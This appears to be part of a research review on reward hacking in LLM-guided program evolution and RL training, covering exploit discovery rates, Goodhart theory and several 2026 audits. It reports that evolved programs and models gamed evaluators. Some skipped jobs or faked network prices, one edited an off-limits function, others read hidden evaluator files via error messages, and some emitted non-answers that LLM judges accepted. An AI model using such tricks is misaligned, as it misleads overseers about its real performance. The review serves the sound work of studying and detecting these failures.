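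Searches do stagnate at budgets that researchers use. On one task, a scheduler for language-model servers, Oved and colleagues found that one method gained nothing after the first 60 of its 200 iterations. But a stalled score does not prove that the hazard has fallen, because the search still proposes new programs, and any of them could exploit a loophole.

### How fast an exploit spreads

After discovery, the population share of exploits depends on how fast selection copies them. Goldberg and Deb calculated the takeover time, meaning the number of generations a single copy of the best candidate needs to fill all but one of the places in a population. They assumed that the search only selects and copies, with no new variation. For a population of N and tournaments among s candidates, the takeover time is approximately

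t* = [ln N + ln(ln N)] / ln s.

With 50 candidates and tournaments of two, this is about 8 generations. With 5,000 candidates it is about 15, so a population a hundred times larger takes only about twice as long. In the population of 50, an exploit with the top score starts in 2% of candidates and reaches 28% after four generations and 92% after seven.

Under proportionate selection, where a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, takeover can be far slower. Goldberg and Deb find that takeover time grows roughly as N ln N when scores are evenly spread, or about 200 generations for 50 candidates. The time also depends on how high the exploit scores. If all the other candidates have equal scores, an exploit that scores eight times as high needs about 4 generations to fill 49 of the 50 places, while one that scores only 10% higher needs about 82. The exploit's share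 of the population therefore partly reflects its severity, whereas in a tournament scores affect that share only through their ranking.

Actual searches also vary their candidates, which can break the exploit in some copies. Chance can also remove it. Filling a generation of 50 by tournaments of two takes 100 random draws, and a single candidate has a 13% chance of never being drawn, however high its score. Unless the search is elitist, the exploit then disappears from the population, and only a full log of candidates would show that it existed. If the exploit takes over, all new candidates descend from it, and selection can refine it to overstate performance even more.

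### Severity as the largest of many errors

A candidate's score is its true value plus an evaluator error. If all n candidates were equally good, the one with the largest error would win, and severity, measured as a difference, would equal that error. How fast severity grows with n depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how common extreme errors are.

| Evaluations | Normal errors, in standard deviations | Heavy-tailed errors | Errors spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
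|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |

The columns for normal and evenly spread errors show expected maxima. The heavy-tailed column shows the typical size of the largest error when an error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that, for large n, the largest of n normal errors grows very slowly, as √(2 ln n). The largest heavy-tailed error of this kind grows as a power of n, here the square root. The largest bounded error soon reaches a ceiling. For instance, an evaluator that reports the share of tests passed cannot overstate the true share by more than 1. But if severity is a ratio, as in the workshop example, it can still be huge when true performance is close to zero.

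An evaluator with noisy scores will overstate the winner's value even if it has no loophole. Smith and Winkler described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. In their example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with normal noise that has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average. The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then usually gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the overstatement at 0.54, rather than the original 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart.

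The transaction-scheduling evaluator that Oved and colleagues used draws a random workload for every evaluation, so they rescored the best program from each run to remove the effect of a lucky draw. Rescoring separates noise from exploits because a program that was only lucky would lose its advantage, while one that drops transactions would keep it. Without this step, measured severity will grow with the budget even in a search that never uses a loophole.

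### Whether more search makes the result worse

The winner's true performance can improve even as its error grows. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that on average half of any high score is true value. The best of 100 candidates then scores about 3.5, of which 1.8 is true value. The best of a million scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is true value. Both the true value and the overstatement nearly double. Severity therefore rises sharply with budget when measured as the difference between score and true value, but stays at about 2 when measured as their ratio.

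*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of a candidate with an extreme score is no better than the average of all candidates. This happens because an extreme score then nearly always comes from one enormous error on an ordinary candidate. If the independent errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without bound as the score does.

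Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends partly on whether the measure's errors are independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low. Optimizing the score then drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the errors is somewhat lighter. Exploits can easily have this dependence, as with the timetable that gets a high score by omitting jobs.

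Gui and colleagues obtain similar results for best-of-N when true quality has an upper limit. If errors are normal, more draws keep improving the winner. With exponential tails, the improvement levels off, and with heavier tails, the winner's quality eventually returns to the average. If errors are largest for poor candidates, even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random pick.

They also looked for such declines in real data, using 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model (a neural network trained to score answers). Declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. With only 32 answers per question, the data provide little evidence about budgets of thousands. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails.

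A hand-written evaluator may behave quite differently from a learned one. It can be exactly right about nearly all candidates and very wrong about a few, so its tail consists of separate loopholes. In the example with three loopholes, each is a hundred times rarer than the one before. If each also overstates performance by ten times as much, the highest severity grows roughly as the square root of n, as in the heavy-tailed column. If all three overstate performance equally, the search keeps finding new exploits but the highest severity stays level. No theorem links a loophole's rarity to its severity, so an experimenter has to measure both.

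The winner exploit rate raises a further difficulty, because exploits must also outscore valid candidates. Yano and colleagues treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a small sample favours the correct answer and a large one favours the wrong answer. With normal scores, the balance tips at roughly

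n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations. Suppose the averages differ by 2 points and the standard deviations by 0.5. The crossover then comes at about 3,000 draws. If the averages differ by 3 points, it comes at about 66 million. The formula is only a rough guide and ignores how common wrong answers are. It nonetheless shows that a modest change in the scores can move the crossover far beyond any affordable budget, so a winner exploit rate near zero in a small experiment is little reassurance about a large one.

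### Rival hypotheses

These calculations suggest four hypotheses about what a larger budget does. The first is that extra evaluations are only more draws at a constant hazard. The second is that selection leads runs towards loopholes, and the third is that runs settle on valid solutions and stop approaching loopholes. The fourth is that evaluator errors have a heavy tail. It concerns severity and may be true together with any of the other three. The predictions below are for repeated runs on a single task with an unchanged evaluator, so that differences between tasks cannot be mistaken for saturation.

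| Hypothesis | Discovery hazard | Run-level exploit rate | One long run or many short runs, for the same total | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More draws only | Flat | Grows in proportion to the budget, then levels off near 100% | Equally likely to find an exploit | Grows slowly if errors are normal |
| Approach by selection | Rises | Grows faster than the budget at first | The long run is more likely to find one | Grows in steps as selection refines an exploit |
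| Saturation | Falls | Can level off well below 100% | The short runs are more likely to find one | Levels off within a run |
| Heavy tail | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Grows as a power of the budget, with rare large jumps |

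## Audits of repeated runs in LLM-guided program evolution

An audit checks what the programs from a known number of runs actually do and counts the exploits, which gives an exploit rate that a collection of cases can't provide. Researchers seldom collect the data for this. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites a review by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had a reported figure for how much results varied between repeated sessions on a sealed test. The most useful audit so far comes from Oved and colleagues at IBM Research.

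### Six hundred runs on five tasks

The IBM group published *Evolution or Illusion?* in September 2026 and the token study in October. Both papers describe the same experimental design and report the same top score to the digit, so they are best read as two analyses of one set of runs. The token study adds the audit but does not replicate the earlier paper.

The runs cover three search methods: OpenEvolve, with a population of 40 programs; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, an adaptive variant. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the variations for all three. Three of the five tasks come from computer systems: transaction scheduling, PRISM (assigning requests to servers that run language models) and Cloudcast (planning a low-cost broadcast of data across a network). The other two are geometry problems. One is packing circles into a square, and the other, the Heilbronn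 problem, is placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 600 runs and 120,000 proposed programs.

In transaction scheduling, the evaluator gives a program three workloads of 100 transactions each and scores it by

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan),

where the makespan is the time the schedules take to finish. The validity check only tests that a schedule is a permutation of the transactions it contains. A schedule with a single transaction is trivially a permutation of itself, so it passes. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 297. Its makespan was 46, for a score of 21,277. The best program that scheduled everything came from EvoX, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386.

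OpenEvolve's best program used the same loophole to a lesser extent. It completed two workloads and left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third, which gave it a score of 4,973. That is only 13% above the score of the best complete schedule, so it would not have looked suspicious.

In September, Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their rankings so that their results would be comparable with earlier work that used the official evaluator. The exploits decided the ranking. AdaEvolve came first with all 40 runs and also had the highest average score per run, at 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the one-transaction exploit. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, and AdaEvolve would have come last without the exploit.

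For the October paper, the group checked the programs directly. On transaction scheduling, they reran programs and counted the transactions placed. On Cloudcast, they measured how much of the data arrived. For PRISM, the logs already recorded the share of requests served. The table counts winners, the best-scoring program from each run. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for small counts.

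| Task | What the evaluator accepts | Winners that are exploits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | 0.9% to 7.1% |
| Cloudcast | no data sent | 2 of 113 | 0.5% to 6.2% |
| Cloudcast | misreported price | 2 of 113 | 0.5% to 6.2% |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | 12% to 26% |
| Circle packing | no loophole found | 0 of 120 | 0% to 3.1% |
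| Heilbronn problem | no loophole found | 0 of 120 | 0% to 3.1% |

Two of the three scheduling exploits came from AdaEvolve. The third must have come from OpenEvolve, since all 40 of EvoX's winners placed every transaction. Removing the exploits cut the headline result on this task, the ratio of AdaEvolve's best score to the best score from independent sampling, from 5.06 to 1.02. In independent sampling, the model writes each program from the task description alone.

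PRISM's high count is probably due to its scoring formula, which adds the share of requests served to the reciprocal of a measure of memory pressure. Good programs score about 26, and the share served can contribute at most 1. A program that rejects 98% of requests therefore loses only 0.98 points, and it can easily gain more than that from the lower memory pressure. Oved and colleagues filter out such programs before comparing methods. Without the filter, each of the three methods would have returned such a program as its best result.

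The misreported price on Cloudcast is the hardest of these exploits to catch. The simulator calculates a plan's cost from network data that the program itself submits, so a program can submit false prices and get a low cost for a plan that does deliver the data. Rerunning the program gives the same false cost. The group caught the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the one the task had provided. One such program was the best program from all of EvoX's Cloudcast runs.

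Another seven Cloudcast winners failed to run a second time. If no program used both loopholes, between 4 and 11 of the 120 winners (3% to 9%) were exploits.

The winner exploit rate ranged from zero to 18% across the five tasks, although all had the same model, methods and budget. The evaluators are the most likely reason, since those for the two geometry tasks check the program's output themselves. Statistics alone don't settle whether transaction scheduling is more prone to exploits than the geometry tasks. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two tasks were equally prone. For transaction scheduling (3 of 120) against one geometry task (0 of 120), p = 0.25, and pooling both geometry tasks lowers it to 0.04. For PRISM against either geometry task, p is below one in a million.

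Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with 40 runs of 200 iterations per method. Three Cloudcast winners misreported their price, so that loophole is not specific to one model. None of the 118 scheduling winners they report on used the scheduling exploit, as all of them placed every transaction. The two models may still produce that exploit at the same rate, because comparing 0 of 118 with the first model's 3 of 120 again gives p = 0.25.

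### More runs or longer runs

Since two of AdaEvolve's 40 scheduling runs ended with the extreme exploit, one can work out how likely a researcher with fewer runs would have been to see it. Choosing k of the 40 runs at random misses both with probability (40 − k)(39 − k) / (40 × 39), so the chance of including at least one is

1 − (40 − k)(39 − k) / 1560.

This probability is 5% for one run, 15% for three, 44% for ten and 76% for twenty. A researcher who made the usual one to three runs would probably have reported a valid result, but a more careful researcher who made twenty would probably have reported a very high score that was invalid. Oved and colleagues point out that only the larger experiment reveals the flaw in the evaluator.

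The formula describes draws from these 40 runs. For new runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 16.5%, so the chance of seeing the exploit in ten new runs could be anywhere from 13% to 84%.

This increase with search budget is real, but it comes entirely from taking more draws. Longer runs seem to have added little, judging by when the exploits appeared. According to the September paper, the best way for AdaEvolve to spend 8,000 proposals on this task was 38 runs of 40 iterations each. The expected best score depends heavily on whether the chosen runs include an exploit, so both exploits had evidently appeared by about iteration 40. The October paper also says that the search found the winning program "early and cheaply".

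If both exploits appeared by iteration 40, the share of runs with an exploit, judging by their winners, was 5% after 40 iterations and still 5% after 200. If the chance of discovery per iteration had stayed constant, that share should have risen to about 23%, or nine runs. The audit is unlikely to have missed a later discovery, because a program scoring near 21,000 would have become its run's winner.

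Two early exploits are only weak evidence of a falling hazard. If two exploits appear at random times in runs of 200 iterations, both will fall in the first 40 about 4% of the time, and the cut-off of 40 was chosen from the same data. OpenEvolve did best with 40 runs of 159 iterations, which suggests that its single, milder exploit reached its final form late in the run and so weighs against a falling hazard. The timing does show that the extreme exploit did not need long optimization, and nothing in these runs suggests a rising hazard.

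One way of dividing a fixed budget into runs can work better than another. With about 800 proposals, the best split for AdaEvolve was 19 runs of 40 iterations. By the formula above, 19 runs have a 73% chance of including an exploit, compared with 19% for four runs of 200 iterations, which use slightly more iterations in total.

The independent samples provide a rough test of whether finding the exploit requires evolution. The group had GPT-5 mini write 8,000 scheduling programs with no parents and no history. The best program must have scored about 4,200, because AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 was 5.06 times as high, so none of them used the exploit in its extreme form. In the evolutionary runs, three winners in 24,000 proposals were exploits, or one in 8,000. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would contain no exploits about 37% of the time. The result is therefore compatible both with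 evolution making no difference and with evolution being necessary.

The 69 top-scoring programs that shared the exploit in the worst scheduling run do not belong in this estimate, because they may all descend from a single discovery.

### An apparent trend with run length

In one set of published runs, exploits seem to become more common in longer searches. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports an exploit in which evolved programs kept all of a language model's working memory when they were supposed to discard most of it. Its run table lists five runs of 100 iterations with no exploit noted. Two of the four 500-iteration runs produced the exploit, as did a run of 1,500 iterations, at iteration 1,264.

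| Runs | Iterations | Population | Islands | Model reasons before writing | Memory to discard | Runs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four early runs | 100 | 200 | 3 | yes | 12% | 0 |
| Fifth early run | 100 | 200 | 3 | yes | 83% | 0 |
| Four larger runs | 500 | 400 to 600 | 9 to 12 | no | 83% | 2 |
| Long run | 1,500 | 600 | 12 | no | 83% | 1 |

Besides running for more iterations, the longer runs had larger populations, more islands and a non-reasoning version of the language model. The researchers suspect that a reasoning model would be more likely to respect an unenforced rule. If they are right, the switch of model could have produced the exploits even without the extra iterations.

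The reward for cheating changed too. Four of the short runs had to discard only 12% of the memory. Their best programs scored between 77 and 86 on the benchmark, against about 96 for a model that discards nothing, so keeping everything would have gained them 10 to 19 points. In the two exploited runs of 500 iterations, the researchers restored the missing characters and tested the same programs again. One score fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and the other from 95.6 to 27.0, so the exploit had added 27 points in one run and 69 in the other. The same exploit can therefore inflate scores by very different amounts, depending on how good the underlying program is.

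The short runs may not have had the loophole. According to the paper, their rules required a program to return exactly the permitted number of memory entries, while the evaluator in the exploited 500-iteration runs did not check this. A program that kept every entry would then have been invalid in the short runs, no matter how many iterations they ran. The account is not entirely consistent, because the long runs nominally had the same requirement and the exploit was still accepted.

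The five short runs are not independent, because the second started from the best program of the first, and the third from the best of the second. Another passage lists 25 iterations for the fifth run instead of 100.

The study's appendices describe four more runs of 500 iterations, none with a reported exploit. One used the same smaller population and three islands as the short runs. Two of the others never produced a competitive program. Including these four, two of eight runs of 500 iterations produced the exploit. The researchers also launched three runs of 1,500 iterations, but two stalled before saving anything. The third took about three weeks.

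Even apart from these differences, the pattern would not require a rising hazard. Suppose every iteration had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the first exploit. Then about 10% of runs would have one after 100 iterations, 39% after 500 and 78% after 1,500. It would be unsurprising to see no exploits in five short runs, or to see them in two of four 500-iteration runs. The counts fit a constant hazard well, but they are too small to be strong evidence for it.

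The long run is more informative as a single case. No exploit took the lead for more than a thousand iterations, and at iteration 1,073 the leading program was a legitimate one that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, an exploit that scored 95.6 replaced it. The exploit had rewritten a function that a comment in the file marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention such markers, and its software did not reject edits outside them.

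### Attempts that failed

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited runs for attempted exploits as well as successful ones. In their system, a language model works as a persistent agent that can write and run its own experiments between evaluations. They compared it with a version that cannot run experiments and with OpenEvolve. The tasks were packing items into bins and dispatching jobs in a simulated workshop, and both used test cases hidden from the search. They ran each of the three methods five times on each task with each of three models, for a total of 90 runs. Each run had 90 evaluations, or up to 180 for OpenEvolve.

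For the audit, Peng and colleagues searched the recorded programs, the feedback, the experiment output and the models' written reasoning for suspicious patterns, such as attempts to open files, and reviewed every match by hand. None of the 90 runs gained access to the evaluator or the hidden test cases, which is compatible with a true rate of such access of up to about 4%.

Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 returned an error message that revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no program used this information. In two runs, programs deliberately caused errors to get results out through the error message, but those results contained nothing about the hidden cases. In three experiments, an agent tried to reconstruct the hidden cases from the scores it had received, for instance by trying random seeds. One agent claimed success, but only 1.1% of its values were correct, which is the rate expected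 from guessing.

In a second set of runs, the task was to find the equation behind a set of data. In the version without experiments, the programs were not supposed to see the data. An error message in one run revealed the evaluator's location. Later programs in that run searched the directory, loaded the data file and sent back calculations in further error messages. These calculations gave the frequency of an oscillation that the run needed for its equation. Whether this counts as an exploit is debatable, because breaking the rules helped the search towards the correct equation. Programs in six other runs looked for the file but did not find it.

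Peng and colleagues then cut the error messages down to one line, blocked programs that open files, and repeated all twelve runs of that version. Programs in six of the new runs still tried to extract information. These attempts were about as common as before, but they no longer succeeded.

The researchers replaced the run that found an exploit, so it is not among the reported results. Replacing it was right for a comparison of search methods, but anyone who counted exploits only in the reported runs would find none. Reporting only the final experiment can therefore bias audits as well as collections of anecdotes.

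These runs also used small evaluation budgets, although an agent could run up to ten experiments before each evaluation, so a run with 90 evaluations could include 900 experiments. Zero successes in these runs is weak evidence about searches with thousands of evaluations. The audit also checked only for access to forbidden information, so it could have missed a program that exploited a gap in the scoring rules without accessing any file.

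### Reviewing every candidate

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built exploit detection into the search. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to edit and test each program. After the program is scored, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs cannot become parents. Because the second agent reviews every scored candidate, the counts include exploits that would never have won.

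The task was to pack 26 circles into a square, maximizing the sum of their radii. The best known results are about 2.636. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens each, and the table gives their averages.

| Model writing the programs | Agents can consult past attempts | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | yes | 568 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | no | 338 | 26 |
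| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | yes | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | no | 101 | 0 |

The paper's text also gives a count of 29 in 352 for the stronger model without access to past attempts. This count may refer to one of the two runs. Without the detector, the stronger model's best scores exceeded ten billion. A sum of radii that large is impossible in a unit square, so severity in these runs had no practical limit.

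Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The number of programs cannot easily explain the difference. If each of the smaller model's programs had independently had an 8% chance of exploiting the evaluator, the chance of seeing no exploits in a run of 101 programs would be about 1 in 5,000. But programs in a run are not independent. One agent's trick can influence later agents, especially if they can read about past attempts. This may be why the share of exploits was twice as high when they could, though with two runs per condition, the difference may also be due to chance. The detector used the smaller model throughout, and Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong.

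In the same experiment, OpenEvolve also ran with GPT-5.2 Codex and 40 million tokens, without an exploit detector. It produced 1,510 programs per run, more than three times as many as Vesper did without its detector. Its highest raw score was 2.54, and no exploit with an impossible score appeared. In OpenEvolve, the model only returns code, while Vesper's agents can open files and run programs in a directory that includes the evaluation code. The actions available to the model in one step evidently mattered more than the number of programs the search evaluated.

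Circle packing was also one of the two clean tasks in the IBM runs, where none of 120 winners was an exploit. Both studies pose the same kind of geometry problem, but they differ in the evaluator and in access to it. An exploit rate therefore describes a whole experimental setup, and a rate for circle packing alone would mean little.

These results do not show a trend with budget, because the paper reports only the total number of flagged programs at one token budget, not when in the run they appeared. The detector also changes the search it measures. Flagged programs have no offspring, so an exploit cannot spread or improve through selection, which it could do in an ordinary run.

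### Exploits that never lead

To save computation, Oved and colleagues went through each scheduling run in order and executed a program again only if its score would beat the best valid one so far. That took about six executions per run instead of 200, so roughly 97% of the programs never had their coverage checked, and the audit could not find exploits that scored too low to take the lead.

An audit that counts only final winners can easily miss a mild exploit, such as a schedule that leaves out some transactions but, like the workshop timetable that dropped ten jobs, never outscores the best valid program. The audit would count that run as clean even though the search has found the loophole, and a descendant that leaves out more transactions could take the lead later. The audit would also miss an exploit that leads for fifty iterations and then loses to a better valid program.

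The 3 in 120 figure is therefore a lower limit for the run-level exploit rate on transaction scheduling, and the audit gives no upper limit. The run-level rate and the winner exploit rate need not move in the same direction as the budget grows. If valid programs keep improving, mild exploits will lose to them more often, and the winner exploit rate can fall while more runs contain an exploit. If selection improves exploits faster than valid programs, the winner exploit rate can rise without any new discoveries.

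Among the tasks in the IBM runs, only PRISM already has the data to separate these cases. Its logs record the share of requests served for every program, and 22 of its 120 winners were exploits, far more than in any other task. Someone with access to the logs could find the first exploit in each run, whether or not it ever became the top-scoring program, and plot the discovery hazard over 200 iterations without rerunning any programs.

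## Experiments in which the loopholes are known in advance

Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the 120 winning programs for circle packing in their audit. This result doesn't show whether the evaluator is sound or has a loophole that neither the searches nor the auditors found. An experimenter who plants a loophole knows it exists, so every run without an exploit can be recorded as a failure to find it.

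A list of known loopholes also lets the experimenter measure recall, the share of those loopholes that a search finds, and compare it across methods and budgets. If the list has ten loopholes and a search finds six, recall is 60%. Detection is easier too, because a program can often check for each exploit on the list, so nobody has to read every candidate. But the list covers only the loopholes known to whoever compiled it, and catching others takes another method, such as a hidden test.

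Researchers published several experiments of this kind in 2026. None ran an evolutionary search at a series of budgets, so none directly measures how exploit discovery scales with budget. They do provide evidence on how quickly searches find known loopholes and what speeds up discovery.

### Loopholes that are too easy

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately wrote faulty verifiers (verifiers are programs that mark an answer right or wrong). The faulty verifier for arithmetic took the first number in a response as its answer, even if the response reached a different conclusion later. Ray drew responses from a fixed pool and counted how many it took to find an exploit, meaning a wrong response that the verifier accepted. Ray found an exploit within two responses in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. With a strict verifier, Ray found none in any trial.

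These counts fit a constant hazard of about 75% per response, which would put the share of runs with an exploit at 94% after two responses and 99.6% after four. They are little use for measuring scaling, because at that hazard almost every run would have an exploit before an evolutionary search finished its first generation.

Ray also ran a small evolutionary search that kept the highest-scoring response templates and mutated them. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, the final batch had an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its responses passed the strict verifier. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of responses passed. Selection spread the exploits, but the search had to discover very little.

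### Rediscovering loopholes in old regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, made the task harder by using loopholes that real institutions had once overlooked. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two recreate real regulations, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, as they stood before amendments closed the loopholes. Liu and colleagues kept the amendments as an answer key. The airline system has ten amendments, including one against hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheap connecting flight and gets off at the connection.

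Another 20 systems are synthetic. A language model wrote each one around a chosen type of loophole, and people checked the result. The last 20 are versions of the synthetic ones in fictional settings, such as a magical academy, with the same rewards and underlying loopholes.

The model under test reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan in ordinary language. The prompt sets a high score as the goal and does not mention loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions, simulates the consequences and calculates the score. It also judges whether a plan exploits the gap that an amendment was meant to close.

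Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each with a budget of 60 plans per rule system:

- Best-of-N sampling writes all its plans independently in one pass.
- Iterated prompting works in rounds, and the prompt lists the loopholes closed so far.
- Evolutionary prompting starts with a population of sampled plans. It picks two parents, favouring high scores, and has the model combine and mutate them.
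- Reinforcement learning updates the model itself after each of ten rounds of six plans.

After each successful exploit, the methods that work in rounds add a rule, or patch, that closes the loophole. The table gives recall, the percentage of amendments in the answer key that at least one plan matched.

| Method | Historical, first plan | Historical, first five | Historical, all | Synthetic, all | Fictional, all |
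|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 33.8 | 45.6 | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterated prompting | 31.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 43.4 | 50.3 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

With the full budget, evolution found about as many of the historical loopholes as independent sampling did. Its recall averaged 55% over all 72 systems, against 53% for sampling. If selection leads a search towards loopholes, the effect was too small to show up clearly in 60 evaluations.

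Evolution leads sampling on the first plan, with a recall of 43.4% to 33.8%, but this is weak evidence that it finds exploits sooner. Its starting population came from the same kind of sampling, so its first plans should have been no better. The lead may come from the order in which each method's plans were counted. It also disappears on the synthetic systems, where first-plan recall was 25.0% for evolution and 26.2% for sampling.

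The rise from the first plan to the full set is measured against the number of successful strategies, in order of discovery, rather than against search budget. This count leaves out failed attempts, so the fifth strategy could have come from the fifth plan or the fiftieth. A single strategy can also match several amendments. One plan for the airline system, written by the model trained with reinforcement learning, matched nine of the ten.

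Errors by the judge could add to the apparent growth. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of a plan and an amendment, which is good for a single decision. But one match is enough to count an amendment as found, so false matches accumulate as more plans are checked. If the judge wrongly matched 1% of unrelated plans, independently each time, then after 50 plans it would count as found about 40% of the amendments that the search had missed.

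The patches also make SocioHack differ from an ordinary evolutionary search, where a loophole normally stays open and copies of a successful exploit can fill the population. In SocioHack, a plan that reuses a closed loophole scores zero, which pushes the search towards new ones. The benchmark therefore measures how many different loopholes a method can find under this pressure. A search that stopped exploring after its first exploit would look much worse on this measure than in a count of runs with an exploit.

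Liu and colleagues extended runs from 10 rounds to 100 only with reinforcement learning, on five historical systems. The number of distinct exploits kept growing and ended between 12 and 65 per system. Many later plans reused an old exploit in wording that complied with the patches, so the growth depends partly on what counts as distinct. Three of the five runs reached their highest score within the first 13 rounds, which suggests that the number of exploits can keep rising long after severity has levelled off. After 100 rounds, the run on the professional basketball salary cap had found only 30% of the amendments.

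On the historical systems, the judge rated the evolved plans highest for severity but lowest for feasibility (1.9 on a four-point scale, against 2.8 for reinforcement learning). Liu and colleagues think the evolved plans relied on invented details about the institutions. If the simulator rewarded those details, the search was exploiting the simulator and not the regulation. In a check on the reinforcement-learning runs, the model could barely predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, but selection in the evolutionary runs could still have favored plans that exploit the simulator.

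### Predicting which loophole comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) looked for a way to predict, before a search begins, which known loophole it will exploit first. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model whose judgments were the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

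Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 types of non-answer. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each type and how often the judge accepted it. A training step had 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded non-answers of one type per step was

exposure = 256 × p × a,

where p is the share of the model's responses that are of this type and a is the share of them that the judge accepts.

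In one run, 2.1% of responses included a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted 61% of these, which gives an exposure of 3.3. Only 0.6% of responses vaguely appealed to theorems, but the judge accepted 90% of them, for an exposure of 1.4. The claim about algorithms was the first to spread rapidly, even though the judge accepted it less often.

Lyu and colleagues defined exploitation as taking off when it rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks, which happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the loophole type with the highest exposure took off first. The type that the judge accepted most often took off first in only six, and the type that the model produced most often in only two. Someone who audited only the judge would therefore have picked the wrong loophole in half of these runs.

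Exposure also predicted the timing. The fitted number of training steps before exploitation took off was about

t = 281 / exposure^1.03,

so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. This is what one would expect if exploitation takes off after a more or less fixed number of rewards. In the main runs, that number was between 234 and 804. Lyu and colleagues then made ten more runs with predictions recorded beforehand. Exposure named the first exploit in nine of them, and all nine took off within the predicted window.

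Exposure divided by 256 is the chance that one response is an accepted exploit, which is the initial discovery hazard for that loophole. Someone running LLM-guided program evolution could estimate this hazard the same way, by sampling programs from the model before the search starts and checking which ones the evaluator wrongly accepts. The estimate would become outdated as the search progressed, because each new program builds on selected parents.

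Similarly, in six of the training runs, a second type of non-answer became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure at the start had predicted the first exploit but not the second.

Exploitation emerged in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem. On hard problems, the judge accepted only about a fifth of responses early in training, so an accepted non-answer received a higher reward than most of the others. On easy problems, it accepted nearly two thirds, so an exploit was rewarded little more than the responses it was compared with. A rewarded exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on the model when the problem was hard.

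Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model were any of the 14 types of non-answer, so Lyu and colleagues inserted non-answers into an earlier stage of training, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs. Each type was inserted at three rates, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. This design provides strong evidence of cause and effect, but little evidence of how often such exploits would appear unaided. Of the ten runs in which non-answers were at most 3.8% of the examples or were not added, only the six with added non-answers led to exploitation.

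### Why evolution may need only one success

In reinforcement learning, one rewarded response changes the model slightly, so an exploit becomes common only after many rewards. Evolutionary search can use a single successful exploit as a parent as soon as it has a score.

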